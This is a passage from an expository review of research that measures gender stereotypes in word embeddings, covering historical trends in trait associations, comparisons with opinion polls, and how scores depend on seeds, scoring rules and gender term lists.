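A mismatch between text and ratings doesn't necessarily mean the embedding is wrong. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2024), in *How Does Stereotype Content Differ across Data Sources?*, studied stereotypes about ten occupations. In their survey, crowd workers described each group in their own words and then rated it for sociability, morality, ability, assertiveness, status and traditional beliefs. The researchers used sentence vectors to score these descriptions, along with stereotypes written by other crowd workers, lists of stereotypes generated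 by ChatGPT, and tweets.

The scores for morality and status agreed best with the ratings, with rank correlations above 0.5 in every source. Agreement was weaker for assertiveness and sociability, which matter most for gender because they are central to agency and communion. For assertiveness, the correlation was only 0.53 even when the same people had supplied both the words and the ratings. Farmers were rated the least assertive but had the second-highest assertiveness score based on the descriptions. The raters seem to have understood "assertive" as pushy, while words such as "strong" and "hard-working" also counted toward the model's score.

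For sociability, the tweets were negatively correlated with the ratings. People rated nurses as very sociable, but many tweets described nurses as frustrated and exhausted during the pandemic. Accountants got low ratings, but some tweets called them "super fun", probably sarcastically. With only ten occupations, a few cases like these can change a correlation a lot, so the smaller differences between sources aren't reliable.

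The study also cites a distinction between rating a group and describing it freely, which helps to explain why text and ratings disagree. People rate both doctors and nurses as warm and competent, but when they describe them in their own words, they mention warmth more for nurses and competence more for doctors. Ratings measure how warm people think a group is, while text also depends on how often warmth comes to mind. "Competent" could therefore be associated more with men in text, even if the writers would rate women and men as equally competent.

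### What does a score measure?

Researchers disagree about what a gender score measures. If "gentle" lies closer to words for women than to words for men, this could mean that people believe women are gentler, that they associate women with gentleness without necessarily believing it, that writers tend to mention gentleness when they write about women, or that women are gentler on average. More than one of these can be true.

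Garg and colleagues treat the scores as measures of shared beliefs. Their regression supports this for occupations, and the weak match for adjectives supports it much less strongly. Durrheim and colleagues also interpret the scores as stereotypes, but ones found in a community's language rather than in anyone's mind. In their view, embeddings describe the biased environment in which people think and act.

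This helps make sense of the mismatches, since a community's language could contain a stereotype that most of its members reject in a survey. But anyone who explains away every mismatch like this can't also cite matches as proof that the scores are valid. Durrheim and colleagues do cite matches. Two of them, neither about personality, are the result for occupations and a correlation of 0.88 between gender scores and ratings for 54 words such as "boxing", "nanny" and "salad".

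The idea that embeddings capture implicit associations comes from the resemblance between WEAT and the Implicit Association Test. An implicit association is one that affects how quickly people respond, whether or not they agree with it. Durrheim and colleagues describe a supporting study by Benedek Kurdi and others, which found that groups closer to warm words were also closer to competent words, both in web text and in implicit tests. This contradicts an influential theory of stereotypes, which predicts that a group's warmth and competence should be unrelated, or that warmer groups should seem less competent.

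That result could have a simpler explanation. "Friendly" and "smart" are both compliments, so groups that people generally like would tend to score higher on both than groups they dislike. The study also covered social groups such as Muslims and professionals rather than individual traits of women and men. To test the idea for traits, researchers would have to measure reaction times and explicit ratings for the same list of adjectives and see which predicted the gender scores better.

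The possibility that scores reflect habits of description is harder to rule out, because an embedding learns from which words appear near each other, regardless of whom they describe. *Sexist textbooks*, a study of gender bias in schoolbooks from 34 countries, gives the example "he went to the doctor". A program that counts words in the same sentence would link "doctor" with a man, although the sentence doesn't give the doctor's gender. In "she missed her gentle father", "gentle" appears near two female pronouns although it describes a man.

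Researchers could keep only sentences that clearly describe the person. Fraser and colleagues similarly kept tweets with sentences such as "Nurses are angry" and discarded those such as "Nurses are going to go on strike". Together with their other filters, this reduced the average number of tweets per group from 118,768 to 2,830. The negative correlation for sociability appeared even in this filtered set. So a sentence can apply an adjective directly to a group and still describe a temporary mood or make a joke rather than express a belief about the group's character.

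Facts about the world affect some scores, as Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan accept for careers. In *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2019), Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues trained separate embeddings on tweets from 51 American regions and 99 countries, and compared their gender biases with statistics on differences in women's and men's opportunities and status. Some of the biases were related to the statistics. The researchers treat the biases as an approximation of cultural attitudes, but people in less equal places might also be writing about the inequality around them.

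The best test of whether the scores reflect belief or fact would use traits on which people's beliefs about women and men differ from how women and men describe themselves. Suppose people think women are more patient, but women and men rate themselves as equally patient. If "patient" still leaned female in text, that would be evidence that the scores reflect belief. Such traits may be hard to find, since women and men in the 62-country study tended to describe themselves in line with the stereotypes.

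## Have the associations changed over time?

In American writing of the twentieth century, stereotypically feminine adjectives gradually became less strongly associated with words for women, while the associations of stereotypically masculine adjectives changed little. English-language books from 1800 to 1999 also suggest that writers came to describe women and men in more similar terms. Opinion polls match the patterns in these texts for some traits but not for warmth, on which Americans came to see a larger difference between women and men.

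### How researchers compare decades

Researchers sort the texts by date, train a separate embedding on each decade, and calculate the gender scores for each one. Most of the historical studies use HistWords, a set of ready-made embeddings released by Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky in 2016. The supplement to *Identifying and predicting stereotype change in large-scale language* describes how they made it. They used skip-gram with four words of context on each side and represented each word with 300 numbers. In the Corpus of Historical American English (COHA), which has about 410 million words, they dropped any word that occurred fewer than 100 times in a decade. In the much larger Google Books collection, the minimum was 500.

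Vectors from different decades aren't directly comparable. Training starts with random numbers, so the direction from "she" to "he" in the 1910 space may mean nothing in the 1990 space. But rotating a whole space leaves every distance inside it unchanged:

‖Qw − Qf‖ = ‖w − f‖

Here Q is any rotation, w is an adjective and f is a female term. A researcher can therefore measure how much closer "gentle" is to the female terms than to the male terms in 1910 and in 1990, and compare the two results. Yao and colleagues used another method on New York Times articles from 1990 to 2016, training the embeddings for all the periods together.

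The comparison also assumes that a score of a given size means the same in each decade. Garg and colleagues checked this with occupations and concluded that a male lean of 0.05 corresponds to a workforce that is about 12% female in any decade. But in their separate regressions for each decade, the same lean would correspond to roughly 9% women in 1910 and 25% in 1990. Much of the difference seems to come from noise, because the r² between scores and workforce composition fell from 0.27 to 0.11. If we predict the scores from workforce composition instead, the slope is nearly the same in both decades, so the scale seems fairly stable.

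### The most female adjectives of 1910, 1950 and 1990

Garg and colleagues ranked their larger list of adjectives in each decade. These were the ten that leaned most towards women, in order.

| Decade | Ten most female adjectives |
|---|---|
| 1910s | charming, placid, delicate, passionate, sweet, dreamy, indulgent, playful, mellow, sentimental |
| 1950s | delicate, sweet, charming, transparent, placid, childish, soft, colorless, tasteless, agreeable |
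| 1990s | maternal, morbid, artificial, physical, caring, emotional, protective, attractive, soft, tidy |

"Charming" was among the ten most female adjectives in every decade until the 1980s, and "delicate" until the 1970s. "Maternal" was at the top in the 1980s and 1990s. "Gentle" was in the top ten in the 1920s, 1940s and 1960s, while "emotional" appeared only in the last two of the nine decades. "Ambitious" was among the ten most male adjectives in the 1920s and 1940s, and "honorable" in all nine decades, perhaps because it was also a title for judges and politicians.

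The researchers point to "hysterical", which was the fifth most female adjective in 1920 but not in the top 100 by 1990. Doctors once used it as a catch-all diagnosis for women, and it later became a more general word. However, "hysterical" is still among the ten most female adjectives in the Google News embedding, and "emotional" is not. The word may have lost its female lean in one collection of texts without losing it in English as a whole.

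Other entries are hard to read as stereotypes. "Transparent", "colorless" and "tasteless" describe liquids as readily as people, and "artificial" may be on the 1990 list because of articles about artificial insemination. In 1980, the third most female adjective was "masculine", probably because writers often discuss masculine and feminine qualities together. Garg and colleagues warn against dwelling on individual words. The lists show only which adjectives leaned furthest towards women, not whether the typical lean grew or shrank.

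### A break around 1970

Garg and colleagues also correlated all the adjectives' scores in each decade with their scores in every other decade. The decades fell into two blocks, with a sharp divide between the 1960s and the 1970s. The researchers connect this divide with the women's movement, which was then campaigning against legal and social barriers in education and work.

The timing fits, but a correlation measures only how much the adjectives' scores changed relative to one another. If every score had shrunk by half, the correlation would still be 1. The divide is therefore evidence that the associations changed, but not that they weakened. It could also have been caused by a change around 1970 in the kinds of text in the corpus.

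Adjectives for intelligence, such as "clever", "logical" and "wise", were strongly associated with men early in the 20th century, then became more associated with women, especially after the 1960s (p < 0.005). Adjectives for physical appearance showed no significant trend (p > 0.2). This suggests that writers began to associate women more with intelligence, but no less with looks.

But the list for appearance contains "bald", "muscular" and "strong" as well as "gorgeous" and "voluptuous". If "muscular" moved towards women and "gorgeous" moved towards men, the average could stay the same while both stereotypes weakened. The finding for intelligence is less affected by this problem, since its words mostly describe the same kind of quality.

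### Feminine traits moved more than masculine ones

Bhatia and Bhatia used the vectors that Garg and colleagues had released and registered their plan of analysis in advance. For each psychological scale, they fitted a line to the scores of its masculine traits and another to those of its feminine traits:

score of trait j in decade t = a + b·t + r_j

The decades run from t = 1 for the 1910s to t = 9 for the 1990s. The term r_j gives each trait its own baseline, so "gentle" can be more strongly gendered than "loyal" throughout the century. The slope b is the average change per decade, and a positive slope means the traits moved towards the male terms.

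They also calculated the average gap between masculine and feminine traits and tested whether it narrowed. The p-value for each result is in brackets.

| Scale | Average gap | Masculine traits, per decade | Feminine traits, per decade | Gap, per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSRI | 0.048 (0.004) | 0.002 (0.096) | 0.007 (<0.001) | −0.006 (<0.001) |
| PAQ | 0.050 (<0.001) | 0.001 (0.559) | 0.005 (0.002) | −0.004 (0.044) |
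| Cejka and Eagly, all | 0.034 (0.002) | 0.001 (0.463) | 0.003 (0.013) | −0.003 (0.135) |
| Cejka and Eagly, personality | 0.029 (0.002) | 0.001 (0.416) | 0.004 (<0.001) | −0.003 (0.049) |
| Cejka and Eagly, cognitive | 0.005 (0.512) | −0.002 (0.352) | 0.004 (0.033) | −0.006 (0.080) |
| Cejka and Eagly, physical | 0.095 (0.034) | 0.001 (0.591) | 0.002 (0.295) | 0.000 (0.871) |

Testing three scales raises the chance of a false positive, so Bhatia and Bhatia used a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.017. At this threshold, the average gap and the trend in feminine traits are significant on all three full scales, but the narrowing of the gap is significant only on the BSRI. No trend in masculine traits is significant, even before correction.

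The changes per decade are small, but they add up to a large share of the gap. On the BSRI, a change of −0.006 a decade totals about −0.05 between the 1910s and the 1990s, which reduces the fitted gap by roughly two thirds, from about 0.07 to 0.02. On the PAQ, the gap falls by about half. Masculine traits still leaned more male than feminine traits at the end of the century.

The change in the gap between feminine and masculine traits is better evidence than the main result, the trend in feminine traits alone. Masculine traits also moved slightly towards the male terms, so some of the feminine trend could reflect a drift in all trait words. A quirk in the gender terms could also shift all the traits on a list in the same direction. Subtracting one group's associations from the other's removes much of this shared movement. The evidence for a change in the gap is firm for the BSRI, suggestive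 for the PAQ and weak for Cejka and Eagly's list.

Bhatia and Bhatia's longer series, which uses every decade from 1830 to 2010, supports the result. The gap narrowed significantly on all three scales and for Cejka and Eagly's personality traits. Bhatia and Bhatia had not planned this test in advance, but it used the same scales and method, so they had little freedom to pick a favourable result.

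The narrowing may not have been steady. On Cejka and Eagly's list, it seems to level off after 1960, before the divide that Garg and colleagues found. If so, the women's movement can't be the main reason for the change in these traits. Bhatia and Bhatia didn't test the shape of the trend, because nine decades are too few to do so reliably.

Physical traits such as "burly" and "petite" had the largest gap, and it didn't change. The researchers had predicted this because men's and women's bodies have changed much less than their roles. The stable gap is also evidence against the idea that newer embeddings simply produce smaller gender scores for every kind of word.

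### Did feminine traits move away from women or towards men?

A relative score can't show which of its two distances changed, so Bhatia and Bhatia also measured the feminine traits' distance from women and from men separately. The results differed for each scale.

- On the BSRI, feminine traits moved away from the female terms, though not significantly (p = 0.071), and their distance from the male terms didn't change.
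- On the PAQ, they moved closer to both, but more so to the male terms.
- On Cejka and Eagly's list, they moved away from both, but more so from the female terms.

The researchers say they don't know how to interpret these results and suspect that some of the changes are purely linguistic. We therefore can't conclude that writers stopped describing women as gentle or started describing men that way.

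Jones, Amin and colleagues (2019), in *Stereotypical Gender Associations in Language Have Decreased Over Time*, found a clearer pattern, but they studied areas of life rather than traits. They measured how close words for women and men were to words for career, family, science and the arts in Google Books from 1800 to 2000. The average gender lean of the four areas fell by almost two thirds, from 0.054 to 0.019. Women became more closely associated with careers, and men with family. The associations of women with family and men with careers didn't change significantly.

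Women and men each gained a new association without losing the old one. Among the three trait scales, only the PAQ resembles this pattern, since its feminine traits moved closest to the gender that had been further away. On the other two scales, the traits seem to have become less typical of women. Jones and colleagues also point out that women entered science and paid work during these two centuries, so part of the trend may reflect that change.

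### Two centuries of Google Books

Both trait studies above measured how much closer each listed adjective was to one gender than to the other. *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings* (Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji, 2022) also compared the complete trait profiles of women and men. The study used about 850 billion words from Google Books and a list of some 600 traits, 400 of which had vectors in every decade from 1800 to 1999. For each decade, it calculated how close every trait was to women and, separately, to men.

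They then correlated the two sets of numbers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the traits closest to women were also closest to men, in the same proportions. The correlation was 0.74 in 1800, 0.84 in 1900, 0.90 in 1950 and 0.94 in 1990. Most traits had always been about equally close to women and men, and by the end of the twentieth century the two sets were nearly the same.

Better data could explain some of this rise, but probably not all of it. Far fewer books survive from 1800 than from 1990, which could make the earlier vectors noisier, and noise lowers correlations. But women's profile in 1800 correlated at 0.93 with their profile in 1810, and men's at 0.89, so the vectors can't be very noisy. A standard correction for noise would raise the 1800 overlap between women and men only to about 0.81, still well below the 1990 figure.

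A more serious doubt is that part of the convergence may reflect changes in the mix of books held by libraries. When the researchers repeated their analysis in COHA, which has a steadier balance of fiction and non-fiction, the overlap between pairs of groups rose less consistently.

The traits that most distinguished women from men changed considerably. These are the top five for each.

| Decade | Women | Men |
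|---|---|---|
| 1800–1809 | charming, lonely, helpless, fair, cordial | independent, practical, decisive, active, responsible |
| 1900–1909 | feminine, charming, untidy, modest, refined | direct, practical, able, honest, bold |
| 1990–1999 | feminine, artificial, abusive, romantic, observant | honest, clever, ignorant, suspicious, tough |

In the nineteenth century, men were broadly associated with competence and women with charm and warmth. Charlesworth and colleagues describe this contrast in every decade, but it is not a fair summary of the 1990s. The ten leading traits for women in that decade include "insightful", "dependent" and "compulsive", but neither "charming" nor "warm". The ten for men include "stupid" as well as "able". Words such as "abusive", "compulsive" and "dependent" sound like the vocabulary of psychology and social work, and may reflect an increase in books on these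 subjects rather than a new view of women's character.

### New words with the same evaluation

The traits in a stereotype can change while the stereotype remains just as positive or negative. To test this, Charlesworth and colleagues took the ten traits most typical of each of 14 social groups in each decade and averaged modern ratings of how positive those traits are, on a scale from −4 to 4. On average, only about a third of a group's top ten traits were still there a decade later. Yet for nine of the groups, including women and men, the average positivity showed no significant trend over 200 years.

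Over the whole period, men's ten most distinctive traits had an average rating of 1.75, compared with 1.15 for women's. Men had the more flattering traits in these books, the reverse of the "women are wonderful" pattern in everyday speech and scripts. The men's list consists entirely of compliments, such as "able", "honest" and "brave", while the women's includes "lonely" and "helpless".

These ratings come from people living today, and readers in 1800 may have viewed "modest" or "meek" more favorably than we do. The lack of a significant trend is also weak evidence of stability, because an average of ten traits can shift a lot when a few of them change.

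A larger study handled both the wording and the ratings more carefully. Kellogg Insight's *How Have Social Stereotypes Changed over the Last Century?* (2023) describes how Charlesworth and three other researchers tracked stereotypes of 72 groups from 1900 to 2015. They distinguish manifest content, which is the traits themselves, from latent content, which is the positivity, warmth and competence that those traits imply.

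The researchers measured manifest change by comparing a group's top ten traits in one decade with its top ten in the next, using the cosine similarity between the words. Replacing "kind" with "friendly" therefore counts as a smaller change than replacing "kind" with "angry". They scored each trait's positivity by comparing it with words such as "good", "pleasant", "bad" and "unpleasant" in historical embeddings, rather than relying on modern opinions. Across the 72 groups, manifest content changed much more than latent content.

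Charlesworth told Kellogg Insight that women "used to be called hysterical; now they're emotional". The two words did change places in Garg and colleagues' rankings, but her remark is an illustration, not a result for women from the 72-group study. The researchers took 36 of the groups from a list of stigmatised identities, such as people with bipolar disorder, and paired each with a contrasting group. An average across these groups doesn't measure how much the evaluation of women changed.

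*Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text* (Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler, 2024) separates several ways a group can keep a bad reputation. "Lazy" might give way to "idle", which means nearly the same, to "helpless", which also implies incompetence, or to "ugly", which is negative for a different reason. This distinction also helps in reading the lists of women's traits. Among the most female adjectives of 1910 and 1990, "sentimental" and "emotional" are near-synonyms, as are "charming" and "attractive" in some uses. "Maternal" and "protective" seem to be more than a change of wording, since nothing on the 1910 list refers to looking after anyone.

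### What people say in surveys

In 2020, Alice Eagly and colleagues published a study combining American opinion polls from 1946 to 2018, with about 30,000 respondents in all. Pollsters asked whether traits were truer of women, truer of men or equally true of both. As Bhatia and Bhatia report, people came to see women as more communal and more competent, while views of agency didn't change.

| Traits | Opinion polls, 1946–2018 | Texts, 1910s–1990s |
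|---|---|---|
| Communion | Women's lead grew | Feminine traits came to lean less female |
| Agency | No change | No significant trend in masculine traits |
| Competence | Opinions of women improved | Intelligence adjectives moved towards women, but a broader set of competence traits showed no significant trend |

The polls and texts agree about agency and partly about competence, but they show opposite trends for communion. The change Bhatia and Bhatia found in texts was a weakening of the feminine stereotypes, while the polls show the stereotype of women's warmth getting stronger. They therefore overstate the similarity when they write that their results parallel the polls because both show stereotypes changing.

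Other surveys give conflicting results. Kristin Donnelly and Jean Twenge analysed BSRI questionnaires from 1993 to 2012 and found that women described themselves as less feminine over time but no more masculine, which fits the texts well. However, these women were rating themselves, and a woman can feel less gentle than her grandmother did and still think women in general are gentler than men. Elizabeth Haines and colleagues compared people's beliefs about women and men in 1983 and 2014 and found little change. When researchers asked people in 2000 to imagine the past and future, respondents expected women to become more masculine but not less feminine, the opposite of the pattern in the texts.

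Survey results can also change because people become less willing to state a stereotype. Between 1933 and the early 2000s, the share of Princeton students who chose "lazy" as a typical trait of Black Americans fell from 75% to 11%, and participants in the later studies were reluctant to report any stereotypes. Respondents might similarly hesitate to call men more intelligent but feel free to call women more affectionate. This could help explain why opinions of women's competence have improved in the polls while women's lead in warmth has grown.

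### Why do texts and polls disagree about warmth?

The scores measure women relative to men. This can't explain why they disagree with Eagly's polls, because the pollsters also asked people to compare women with men. It better explains disagreements with surveys that measure women separately, as Donnelly and Twenge did.

Changing genres are a more plausible cause in Google Books, where the share of scientific non-fiction changed over time, because scientific prose rarely uses words like "tender". They should affect COHA less, since each decade has a similar mixture of fiction, news and other writing. Bhatia and Bhatia describe their vectors as based on COHA alone, but Garg and colleagues, who supplied the vectors, describe them as trained on COHA and Google Books together. If Garg and colleagues' description is right, genre could still be part of the explanation. Changes in the subjects of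 novels and newspapers could also contribute, even in a balanced corpus.

Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler checked their results for 58 stigmatised groups in both collections and found each time that negativity had stayed stable. This agreement supports their finding, but it doesn't settle what caused the change in the traits associated with women.

Words can also change their meaning, as "gay" did when it stopped meaning "joyful". Charlesworth and colleagues found that such changes don't fully explain why traits became more or less associated with a group. In the 72-group study, shifts in the meaning of the groups' names didn't predict how much stereotypes of those groups changed. A general shift in meaning across the BSRI's feminine list therefore seems unlikely, but with only 15 words, a change in the meaning of two or three could noticeably affect the average.

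The two kinds of evidence also cover different traits. The feminine words from the BSRI include "gullible", "childlike" and "yielding" as well as "warm" and "affectionate", and the PAQ's include "submissive" and "passive". If writers stopped presenting women as weak and obedient, the average female lean of these lists would fall even if women's association with warmth grew. This explanation fits the findings that "emotional" became more strongly associated with women in the texts and that the separate set of warmth traits Bhatia and Bhatia tested showed no significant trend. A simple test would be to measure the warm and submissive traits separately.

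The texts and polls also cover different periods. The texts in the main analysis run from the 1910s to the 1990s, and the polls from 1946 to 2018. Some of the weakening in the texts may have come before the first poll, and some of the growth in women's lead after the last book. Publishing delays and reprints would make the texts lag behind opinion, but a lag alone can't explain why the associations weakened in the texts while women's lead grew in the polls.

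The most likely remaining reason is that women appear in different kinds of stories. A newspaper in 1910 might mention a woman mainly as a wife or mother, while one in 1990 might also mention her as a lawyer, a senator or a defendant. "She" would then occur in a wider range of contexts, and "tender" would be less distinctive of those contexts, even if readers still thought women were more tender than men. Jones and colleagues found a growing association between women and careers, which fits this account, but they didn't test whether it affected the associations with traits.

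## How much do the scores depend on the researcher's choices?

An adjective usually gets much the same gender score when a researcher retrains the same embedding, but choosing different gender terms can move it from the female side to the male side. The scoring rule and the training algorithm also affect the score. These are questions of reliability, meaning whether a measure gives the same result when something changes that shouldn't matter. A reliable score needn't reflect a stereotype, since "gentle" could consistently lie near words for women for some unrelated reason. But a score that changes sides whenever "man" replaces "he" is hard to interpret.

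### Training the same embedding again

The random numbers at the start of training depend on a value called a seed. Du and colleagues measured how much the seed affects the scores. They trained skip-gram and GloVe embeddings on three corpora: posts from a Reddit science forum, posts from a Reddit history forum, and a set of Wikipedia articles. For each combination of corpus and algorithm, they trained 32 embeddings that differed only in their seed, for a total of 192.

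They then scored words using 23 pairs of gender terms, such as "uncle" and "aunt", and three rules: the cosine difference, RIPA and the nearest-neighbour count. The words came from five lists: two of occupations, the 230 adjectives from Garg and colleagues' study, 10,000 common English words, and the full vocabulary of each corpus.

The researchers measured consistency with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 when repeated measurements agree perfectly. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.75 are good. Most words had an ICC above 0.6 across the 32 seeds, whichever rule they used. In the skip-gram embeddings of Wikipedia, about one in 10,000 common words fell below 0.5, compared with about one in 1,000 in the full vocabulary. Rare words were less stable, so the score for "peaceable" needs more caution than the score for "kind". On the history forum, shorter skip-gram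 vectors or fewer rounds of training gave broadly similar results.

Many trait studies use embeddings that someone else trained, such as HistWords. A downloaded embedding usually comes from a single training run, so the random seed still affects the scores, but researchers can't tell how much from that embedding alone.

### Rules that correlate but don't agree

Agreement between the three rules was low for most words, even though their scores were highly correlated. The cosine difference had a correlation of 0.92 with RIPA and 0.90 with the neighbour count, and the correlation between RIPA and the neighbour count was 0.84.

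These results are compatible because they measure different things. The correlations compare words with each other. The agreement test takes one word at a time and compares the scores it gets from the 23 gender pairs under each rule:

ICC = (MS_R − MS_E) / (MS_R + (s − 1) · MS_E)

Here s is the number of rules, MS_R measures how much the word's score varies from one gender pair to another, and MS_E measures the variation left after subtracting the averages for each pair and each rule. An invented example with two rules and three pairs shows how much the two results can differ.

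| Adjective and rule | he/she | man/woman | father/mother | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gentle, rule A | −3 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| gentle, rule B | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 |
| ambitious, rule A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| ambitious, rule B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Both rules give "gentle" an average of −2 and "ambitious" an average of 2. But for each adjective, the pair with the highest score under rule A has the lowest under rule B, so MS_R is zero and the ICC is −1, the lowest possible value for two rules.

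Differences in scale can also lower the ICC, since neighbour counts run from −1 to 1 and most cosine differences are much smaller. Du and colleagues mention comparing normalised magnitudes, so they presumably dealt with this.

Most trait studies average over many gender terms and then compare adjectives, so the low agreement matters less for them than the correlations do. Still, the rules aren't interchangeable. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, two rules with a correlation of 0.84 put two randomly chosen words in the same order about 82% of the time, and two rules with a correlation of 0.92 do so about 87% of the time. The figures may be lower for trait adjectives alone, because words such as "actress" get strong scores under any rule and raise the overall correlation.

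The researchers plot the 230 adjectives as a separate group but give no figures for them, and their general conclusions cover all the lists. In a regression that also accounted for frequency and other properties, adjectives differed from nouns and verbs by less than 0.01 in consistency across both seeds and rules, so the adjectives don't seem unusually unreliable.

The same regression attributed 43% of the variation in agreement between rules to the training algorithm and only 3% to the corpus. For consistency across seeds, the figures were 18% and 1%. These shares are rough because there were only two algorithms and three corpora. They also don't show which algorithm is better, because the researchers left most settings at their defaults. Even so, a comparison of scoring rules in GloVe may not hold for skip-gram.

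### Swapping the gender terms

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, scored 320 occupations in the Google News embedding with ten pairs of gender terms, one pair at a time. Only about a quarter of the occupations had scores with the same sign for all ten pairs under the cosine difference or RIPA, and less than 15% did under the neighbour count. Switching from one pair to another changed an occupation's score by more than a standard deviation about two thirds of the time.

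Under RIPA, "surgeon" leaned male with "he" and "she" but female with "man" and "woman". Under the cosine difference with "he" and "she", "surgeon" leaned male but "surgeons" leaned female. When the researchers replaced "guy" and "gal" with "Guy" and "Gal", the two sets of results agreed hardly better than chance, perhaps because "Guy" is also a man's name.

The geometry explains how a swap can reverse a sign. Subtracting "she" from "he" gives one direction in the space, and subtracting "woman" from "man" gives another. Zhang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.5 between such directions, which is high for an embedding but still means an angle of 60 degrees. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the pronoun direction is (1, 0) and the noun direction is (0.5, 0.87). If "loyal" is at (−0.3, 0.3), its scores are:

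he/she: −0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = −0.30

man/woman: −0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.87 = 0.11

"Loyal" therefore leans female with the pronouns and male with the nouns, although its vector and the scoring rule are the same. If words were scattered evenly in all directions, a 60-degree change of axis would reverse the sign for a third of them. When Zhang and colleagues replaced "man" and "woman" with "king" and "queen", 28% of the occupations changed sign under RIPA. Words with scores near zero are the most likely to change sign.

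They also tested 58 trait words based on the Bem Sex Role Inventory, including related forms such as "assertiveness" and "tenderly". They used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between the side each word fell on and Bem's classification, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These are the results for the cosine difference.

| Gender terms | Agreement with Bem (kappa) |
|---|---|
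| father/mother | 0.45 |
| guy/gal | 0.39 |
| his/her | 0.37 |
| he/she | 0.35 |
| himself/herself | 0.14 |
| man/woman | 0.07 |
| son/daughter | 0.03 |
| male/female | 0.01 |
| John/Mary | −0.03 |
| boy/girl | −0.08 |

If about half of the words fall on each side, a kappa of 0.45 means that roughly 73% are on the side Bem's list suggests, and 0.07 means 54%. "Man" and "woman", the most obvious choice, do little better than chance. "Father" and "mother" may do best because feminine items such as "affectionate", "tender" and "understanding" often describe parents.

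However, kappa does not account for how far a word's score is from zero. If nearly every trait leaned male when measured with "man" and "woman", but the feminine traits leaned less male, kappa would be near zero even though the scores separated the two lists well. The results are therefore stronger evidence against classifying traits by sign than against comparing lists. They also make it less surprising that Charlesworth and colleagues and Bailey and colleagues, who used different gender terms, disagreed about whether traits lean female overall.

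Some researchers still classify words by the sign of their score. *Guilt by Association* (2026) sorts 124 concepts into female and male using one fixed list of five words for each gender. Some of the concepts score only 0.003 in either direction, so a small change to either list could reverse their classification.

### Why longer lists help

Du and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion about gender terms: their 23 pairs were mostly consistent with one another. They used Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how well the items on a questionnaire fit together, and most values were at least the conventional minimum of 0.7. But alpha rises with the number of items. If all the pairs have equally variable scores, it depends only on the number of pairs k and the average correlation r between them:

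alpha = k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

With 23 pairs, an average correlation of 0.1 gives an alpha of 0.72. An average over 23 pairs can therefore be fairly reliable even though any two pairs often disagree, as Zhang and colleagues found, which is a good reason to use many pairs. The alpha values may slightly overstate the list's reliability, because it contains near-duplicate pairs such as "brother"/"sister" and "brothers"/"sisters". Singular pairs gave more stable results across seeds than plural ones.

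A longer list helps only if its words are suitable. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) traced the origins of 178 word lists from 18 influential papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research. One published list of female terms includes "baker", "counselor", "nanny" and "socialite", so it already contains stereotypes about women's work.

One study tested six published lists of female terms on embeddings of book reviews, measuring how close each list was to unpleasant words. The choice of list made little difference for romance novels, but the results varied widely for history and biography. Depending on the list, a researcher could conclude that reviews of the two genres treat women similarly or very differently.

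Antoniak and Mimno also measured how well lists of male and female terms separated in an embedding of Wikipedia articles, on a scale from 0 to 1. Family words such as "brother" and "sister" scored 0.91. Lists that contrasted words such as "fraternal", "wizards" and "manservant" with words such as "sororal" and "witches" scored 0.38. The choice of word pairs also matters when researchers build a gender axis with principal component analysis. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the pairs, so that "he" might be matched with "woman", no single direction dominated.

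Adding word pairs to a gender axis can change the size of a result without changing its direction. Guilbeault and Desikan repeated their test of abstract words in Chinese with two gender axes. The correlation between how male and how abstract a word was came to about 0.10 with five pairs and 0.19 with ten. The longer list included words for family and social roles, and the most male words on its axis included terms for an elder brother and for succeeding to a throne. The axis with the new pairs apparently measured family rank in part, as well as gender. The frequency of the gender terms can also affect results. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) tests this by removing sentences that contain "he".

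### Resampling the words

Researchers can use a bootstrap to show how much a result depends on the particular words in a list. Sakai, Kwak and colleagues (2025) did this in *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar–Postwar Transition*. They trained an embedding for every year from 1900 to 1999 and scored words for home, work and politics against 20 pairs of gender terms. For each year, they recalculated the score 1,000 times with new lists drawn at random from the original ones, so that some words appeared more than once and others not at all. They then reported the range that contained the middle 95% of the results.

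A trait study could do the same with Bem's 15 feminine adjectives. If the average leaned female only when the sample included "feminine", the range would be wide, and readers would know not to rely on the average.

The Japanese ranges are surprisingly narrow, too narrow to see in the published graph. The politics list has only 35 words, and its average score moved about 0.012 towards women between 1946 and 1998. Even if the words' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.03, the list's 95% range would extend about 0.01 in each direction, nearly as much as the whole change. The scores may vary much less than that, or the ranges may describe the average of the 1,000 rounds, which would make them far too narrow.

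Even a correct bootstrap resamples only the words already on the list, so it can't show how the scores would change with a different psychologist's traits. It also doesn't account for variation from the seed or the corpus. Antoniak and Mimno accounted for the corpus by training 20 embeddings on resampled sets of its documents, which is slower than resampling words.

### Reporting what lies behind an effect size

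Wolfe and colleagues' multilevel test, the ML-EAT, gives each list's own association and the underlying cosines. This makes a result easier to interpret but not more stable. The test sorts results into nine patterns, according to whether each list leans significantly one way, the other way or neither.

Wolfe and colleagues found that the two word lists being compared leaned in opposite directions in only two of the ten original WEAT tests, the one comparing flowers with insects and the one comparing musical instruments with weapons. In the test of gender and careers, female names were significantly closer to family words, but male names had no significant association with either family or careers.

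The extra levels are especially useful for historical comparisons. In the HistWords embeddings, neither the mathematics words nor the arts words had a significant association with men or women from the 1940s onwards. Yet the top-level WEAT effect for the two lists fell to 0.07 around 1960 and rose to 1.25 in the 1990s. A historian who saw only that effect might have tried to explain the return of a stereotype when there is little evidence that it returned.

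### Correcting for crowded vectors

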